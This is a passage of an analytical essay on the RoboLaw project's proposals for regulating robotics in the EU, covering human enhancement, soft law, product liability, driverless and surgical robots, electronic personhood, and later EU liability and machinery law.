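The case for European action rests on free movement, because enhancement seems to fall outside the EU's direct powers. Palmerini asks whether clinics in a country that allows a procedure could advertise in one that bans it, and whether a country with a ban could turn away an EU citizen who had undergone the procedure abroad. She points to the 1991 *Grogan* case, about Irish students who distributed information on British abortion clinics. The EU's Court of Justice held that abortion was a service under EU law, but that the students could not rely on the freedom to provide services because they had no economic link to the clinics. A clinic advertising its own enhancements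 would have a stronger claim, so a country acting alone could find it difficult to maintain a ban.

Palmerini recommended an informed public debate, more publicly funded research and timely EU guidelines. Some research was already under way, including NERRI, an EU-funded project on neuro-enhancement. The European Parliament later addressed enhancement in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), but this was a resolution with recommendations to the Commission, not the set of guidelines Palmerini wanted. A commentary on Robohub went further than she had, calling for special regulation of enhancement, which it considered quite likely the most important bioethical issue of the near future.

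Binding law has closed part of the gap. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices also applies its safety requirements to a short list of products with no medical purpose, including some equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. It does not cover an exoskeleton designed only to make a healthy worker stronger, and it does not settle who should have access to enhancement or how to protect those who refuse it.

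## What the EU was asked to do on liability, standards and legal instruments

In the Parliament paper, part of the collection by Heusel and colleagues, Palmerini recommends that the EU combine a framework of common European principles, a voluntary code for people who research and build robots, and binding rules on specific issues. Those issues include liability, privacy, safety standards and the qualifications of robot operators.

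The model for the voluntary part is the Commission's 2008 code for nanotechnology research. Palmerini suggests that any robot designed and made according to a similar code should count as safe and ethically acceptable, and therefore fit for sale throughout Europe. Manufacturers would then have a commercial reason to follow it. But a medical robot would still need its CE marking, and if following the code were enough to sell a robot across Europe, the code would work much like binding law.

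Soft law suits robotics in some ways. Research teams often work across several countries, technical bodies can amend a standard without waiting for a legislature, and companies accept rules more readily when people in their own field wrote them. But Palmerini also explains that soft law is not enough, because rules that have to fit many legal systems tend either to stay vague or to deal only with technical safety, and neither kind protects fundamental rights. Compliance is also voluntary, so soft law cannot give robot makers the legal certainty they had wanted from RoboLaw.

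The EU has since used codes in similar ways. The European Parliament attached a charter to its 2017 resolution on robotics, with a code of conduct for engineers and another for research ethics committees. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in 2025, is closer to Palmerini's idea because developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. This resemblance is not evidence that RoboLaw inspired the code.

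### Separating safety from compensation

Product liability law is supposed to make manufacturers careful, through the threat of paying damages, and to compensate victims. Bertolini thinks it does both badly. Proving that a robot's design is defective takes complex litigation, which uses up much of the damages and discourages some victims from suing.

Leenes and colleagues add a European argument about safety to the American research they cite. Many member states have had few product liability cases, but there is no reason to assume that products sold in Europe are inherently safer than American ones, so other rules and standards may be protecting consumers. Another possible explanation for the small number of cases is that Europeans with public healthcare and social insurance have less need to sue.

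Bertolini proposes that different institutions handle safety and compensation. Independent technical bodies would write safety standards for each narrow class of machine, such as upper-limb prostheses, and update them frequently. A binding EU law would require manufacturers to meet those standards before selling their machines. Insurance or a fund would compensate the victims of any remaining accidents, and manufacturers of certified machines would face fewer lawsuits or none.

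The EU's existing safety laws were much too broad for regulating robotics. The medical devices directive covered both exoskeletons and surgical gloves, and the machinery directive covered almost any assembly with a moving part.

Bertolini discusses three ways to reduce a manufacturer's liability: an exemption, a cap on damages and a no-fault scheme like the one for prostheses. The cap is the least attractive because victims would still have to win in court and lawmakers would have to guess the right amount. A high cap would not reassure manufacturers, and a low one would leave badly injured people without enough money.

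### The evidence from small aircraft

This plan works only if manufacturers stay careful when victims cannot sue them. Bertolini's main evidence that they would is the General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA), a 1994 American law on small planes. The Parliament paper describes it as a liability exemption for "commercial aircrafts" that rescued a collapsing industry without causing more accidents. Bertolini also relies on it in his Robohub article.

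GARA is much narrower than that. It applies to aircraft certified for fewer than twenty passengers, and only when they are not flying scheduled passenger services, so it does not protect the makers of ordinary airliners. Even for the aircraft it covers, it only blocks most lawsuits over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the aircraft's first delivery, and each replacement part starts its own 18-year period. People injured on the ground can still sue, as can victims if the manufacturer knowingly hid relevant safety information from the aviation regulator. A company that designed a new plane in 1995 therefore remained liable for defects in each one for 18 years after its delivery.

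The accident study that Leenes and colleagues cite is *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok. They used the 18-year limit as a natural experiment. Accidents became less likely once a plane passed the limit, and there were signs that owners and pilots took more care. This fits the theory that people are more cautious when they cannot expect the manufacturer to compensate them.

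That is useful evidence about owners and pilots but weak evidence about designers, since a manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago. RoboLaw's exemption would apply from the day of sale, so manufacturers would know about it while designing the robot.

The industry recovered only partly. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978, fewer than 1,000 in 1994 and just under 3,000 in 2000. GARA supports the claim that ending liability for old products need not cause more accidents, but it does not show that new robots would be equally safe if their makers were exempt from the start.

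### Driverless cars

Lawmakers need to decide what counts as a defect in a driverless car before they decide who should pay for its accidents. According to Marini and Aprea, the Guidelines offer two tests. A car could be defective if it had an accident that an ordinary driver would have avoided or, under the stricter test, one that the best driver would have avoided. The stricter test could delay the cars' arrival, but any car that passed it would be hard to oppose on safety grounds.

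Bertolini describes two ways to organise insurance. Under third-party insurance, the car's owner must buy a policy, and the insurer pays the people the car injures. Under first-party insurance, victims claim from their own insurer or from a special fund, and need only show that a driverless car was involved. According to CORDIS, the Tilburg group thought other countries should seriously consider Sweden's first-party system. Bertolini wanted an EU-wide solution so that people could use their cars in every member state.

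The team was less united on manufacturers' liability. An insurer that has paid a victim may be able to recover the money from the manufacturer of a defective car, so insurance alone does not remove the manufacturer's risk. Bertolini therefore suggested exempting manufacturers whose cars meet the technical standards. The Tilburg group instead saw insurance as a way to reduce the chilling effect "without compromising the incentive function of product liability law".

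The Tilburg position seems more convincing, partly because some car manufacturers chose to accept liability. Leenes and colleagues mention in a footnote that Volvo's chief executive announced in October 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, and that other manufacturers followed. Smaller companies might not be able to afford such a promise, but it suggests that liability would not stop the whole industry.

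Britain chose something close to the Tilburg approach in its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, who can include the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This similarity does not establish that British lawmakers took the idea from RoboLaw.

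### Surgical robots

An accident with a surgical robot can involve the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer. Bertolini proposed holding surgeons liable only for negligence, which would let a judge consider everything that affected their performance. He wanted the same standard throughout the EU, because a surgeon may one day operate remotely on a patient in another country.

Patients have to prove negligence to win against a surgeon, but not against the maker of a defective surgical robot. Bertolini worried that patients would therefore blame the robot for surgeons' mistakes, which could drive companies out of a market that had only a few. He suggested limiting patients' right to sue the manufacturer. They could still sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for a fault in the robot, and the hospital could then sue the manufacturer.

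This could be convenient for patients, since the hospital is nearby and chose the robot. But a hospital may hesitate to sue a supplier whose machines it uses every day. Direct lawsuits can also clarify a manufacturer's duties. Leenes and colleagues mention a case in which a patient's family sued Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci robot. In 2013 a jury in Washington State cleared the company of failing to prepare a surgeon adequately. In February 2017 the state's supreme court ordered a new trial because the company also had a duty to warn the hospital.

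The da Vinci system can record every command during an operation, but patients could not normally see the recording. Bertolini recommended a law giving it to them on request. This is one of his best proposals, because the recording would help courts identify the real cause of an accident. The GDPR now gives people a right to copies of their personal data, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that patients can obtain a first copy of their medical records free, even if they want it for a lawsuit. It is less clear whether this right covers all the technical data in a robot's log.

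"Guidelines on Regulating Robotics" proposed a certificate for surgeons who use robots, to prevent accidents. In 2014 any doctor with access to a surgical robot could operate with it, regardless of experience. Under the proposal, medical faculties or university hospitals would train surgeons through lectures, simulators and participation in real operations. Surgeons would have to renew the certificate periodically and update it for more advanced machines. A common certificate would also make it easier for them to work in other member states.

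The Parliament paper supports this proposal with an example that is awkward for its argument about liability. After many American lawsuits over poor training, Intuitive Surgical worked with the US Department of Defense to select ten hospitals and research institutions to develop a training protocol. Lawsuits against a manufacturer therefore seem to have helped produce the kind of training that RoboLaw wanted.

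EU law still does not require surgeons to hold a certificate, though the 2017 medical device regulation requires manufacturers to state in their instructions whether users need special training.

### Care robots and legal personhood

Users of care robots may be unable to prove what went wrong. Bertolini recommends fitting the robots with black boxes that record their inputs, interactions and, where possible, choices. These recordings would be valuable in court, but they would also contain a lot about the user's private life, so the law would need to restrict who could see them.

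He also suggests that, in some cases, the law could make a care robot a legal person, much like a company. The owner would give the robot money, which it would use to pay for any damage. If people paid for the robot's services, part of the income could go to the owner as a dividend and the rest could cover claims. Investors could buy and sell shares in the robot. None of this depends on the robot being conscious or deserving rights. The CORDIS summary adds that the robot would have to be able to own property, the state would need a register, and somebody would have to represent the robot in court.

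Like a company, a robot with legal personhood would limit its owner's losses, so a victim could go uncompensated if the damage exceeded the robot's funds. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring adequate capital or insurance, but Bertolini accepts that insurance could achieve some of the same results without personhood. Insurance alone looks simpler if the only aim is compensation.

He was more tentative about users' liability. They could insure themselves, but this would put much of the cost on elderly and disabled people. He thought a no-fault scheme might be better for them, but that it was too early to choose one.

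### Who writes the standards

RoboLaw's proposals would give a lot of power to the organisations that write technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts. Palmerini questions whether private bodies will put constitutional values ahead of self-interest. Leenes and colleagues share this concern and think less powerful groups, including the people who use robots, may lose out. They cite research on drone regulation in Canada, where civil society groups were left out of the process. Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019), in *Robots, standards and the law*, describe private standards as competing with public policymaking.

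Leenes and colleagues reply that soft law should only supplement rules based on a strong framework of rights, and that private bodies should not settle sensitive questions alone. In their example of medical device cybersecurity, legislation would set general principles, independent technical bodies would write detailed standards, and manufacturers would have to build in security from the design stage.

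This is a reasonable answer for most standards, but it does not fully address Bertolini's liability plan. Under the law of 2014, a manufacturer that met all the safety requirements could still be liable if its product was defective, so courts offered some protection against a weak standard. If certification ended liability, companies that helped write a standard would also be helping to decide when people could sue them. Bertolini does insist that the standards bodies must be competent and independent, and lawmakers would need to ensure this before granting any exemption.

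Standards have since become somewhat narrower in scope. ISO had already adopted one for personal care robots by 2014, and one for robotically assisted surgical equipment followed in 2019. Standards may also become easier for the public to access. Palmerini had worried about public access to privately written rules, and in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had wrongly refused to disclose four European standards on toy safety.

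### The 2017 resolution and "electronic persons"

RoboLaw's influence on the Parliament's 2017 resolution is well documented. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, the member who led the work on the resolution, said in an interview with Weng (2016), *A European perspective on robot law*, that she had learned about the project at a workshop in autumn 2014 and that its results "laid the cornerstone of our work". Her statement is better evidence than Sant'Anna's account of its own researcher's impact.

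The resolution and the project's final report also share the statement that "there are no legal provisions that specifically apply to robotics". On surgical robots, the Parliament called for minimum professional requirements and the "highest degree of professional competence", a phrase Bertolini had used in 2014. The Parliament also wanted black boxes in advanced robots and asked the Commission to study compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

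The National Law Review went further, describing RoboLaw's reports as the basis of the resolution. That overstates their influence, because the Parliament rejected some of the team's main ideas. It wanted common EU definitions of smart robots and treated increasing autonomy as a reason to question the existing liability rules. It also opposed restricting the damages people could recover for personal injury just because a robot had caused it. That position is hard to reconcile with a cap on damages, although the Parliament was willing to consider limited liability for manufacturers and others who paid into a fund.

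The most disputed option that the Parliament asked the Commission to examine was making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for the damage they caused. The Parliament also stated in the resolution that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. In April 2018 more than 150 experts nevertheless signed an open letter opposing the idea. They argued that the comparison with companies fails because humans represent and direct a company.

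This objection is stronger against the Parliament's version than against Bertolini's. He had proposed personhood as a financial arrangement in which a human owner supplied the money and ultimately bore the cost. The Parliament connected it with autonomy, which RoboLaw had said should not be decisive. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use the new status to avoid responsibility, a concern that applies to both versions. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

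### Later liability and safety law

In May 2017 the Commission responded to the resolution with plans that would affect product liability, product safety and insurance for autonomous cars, according to the National Law Review. RoboLaw therefore had at least an indirect influence on the Commission's agenda. Its influence is much harder to find in the content of the laws that followed.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive takes nearly the opposite approach to Bertolini's. It makes clear that software is a product and helps victims sue manufacturers. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided that the victim shows a defect is likely. Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, and it covers products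 that reach the market after that date.

The directive deals with the problem of proof that RoboLaw identified, but it keeps the manufacturer liable instead of moving compensation to a fund. It also removes the option of capping a manufacturer's total liability, which the 1985 directive allowed. Member states may use compensation schemes only as a last resort, when no liable company exists or none can pay.

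In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. National law still largely governs negligence claims, so the EU has no uniform standard for robotic surgeons of the kind Bertolini wanted.

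Safety law has moved a little closer to RoboLaw's recommendations. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety systems that use machine learning. Software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. This requirement resembles a black box, but its purpose is to let authorities check compliance, whereas Bertolini wanted recordings that would help establish liability. The 2017 medical device regulation does not separate safety from compensation, since it requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for possible liability claims.

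In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible for compensation, and uniform rules to prevent national laws from diverging. He still wanted to spare victims a complicated dispute over who had caused the harm. In 2014 he had mostly treated strict liability as a threat to useful robots, but by 2025 he preferred it as a way to compensate the people they injure.
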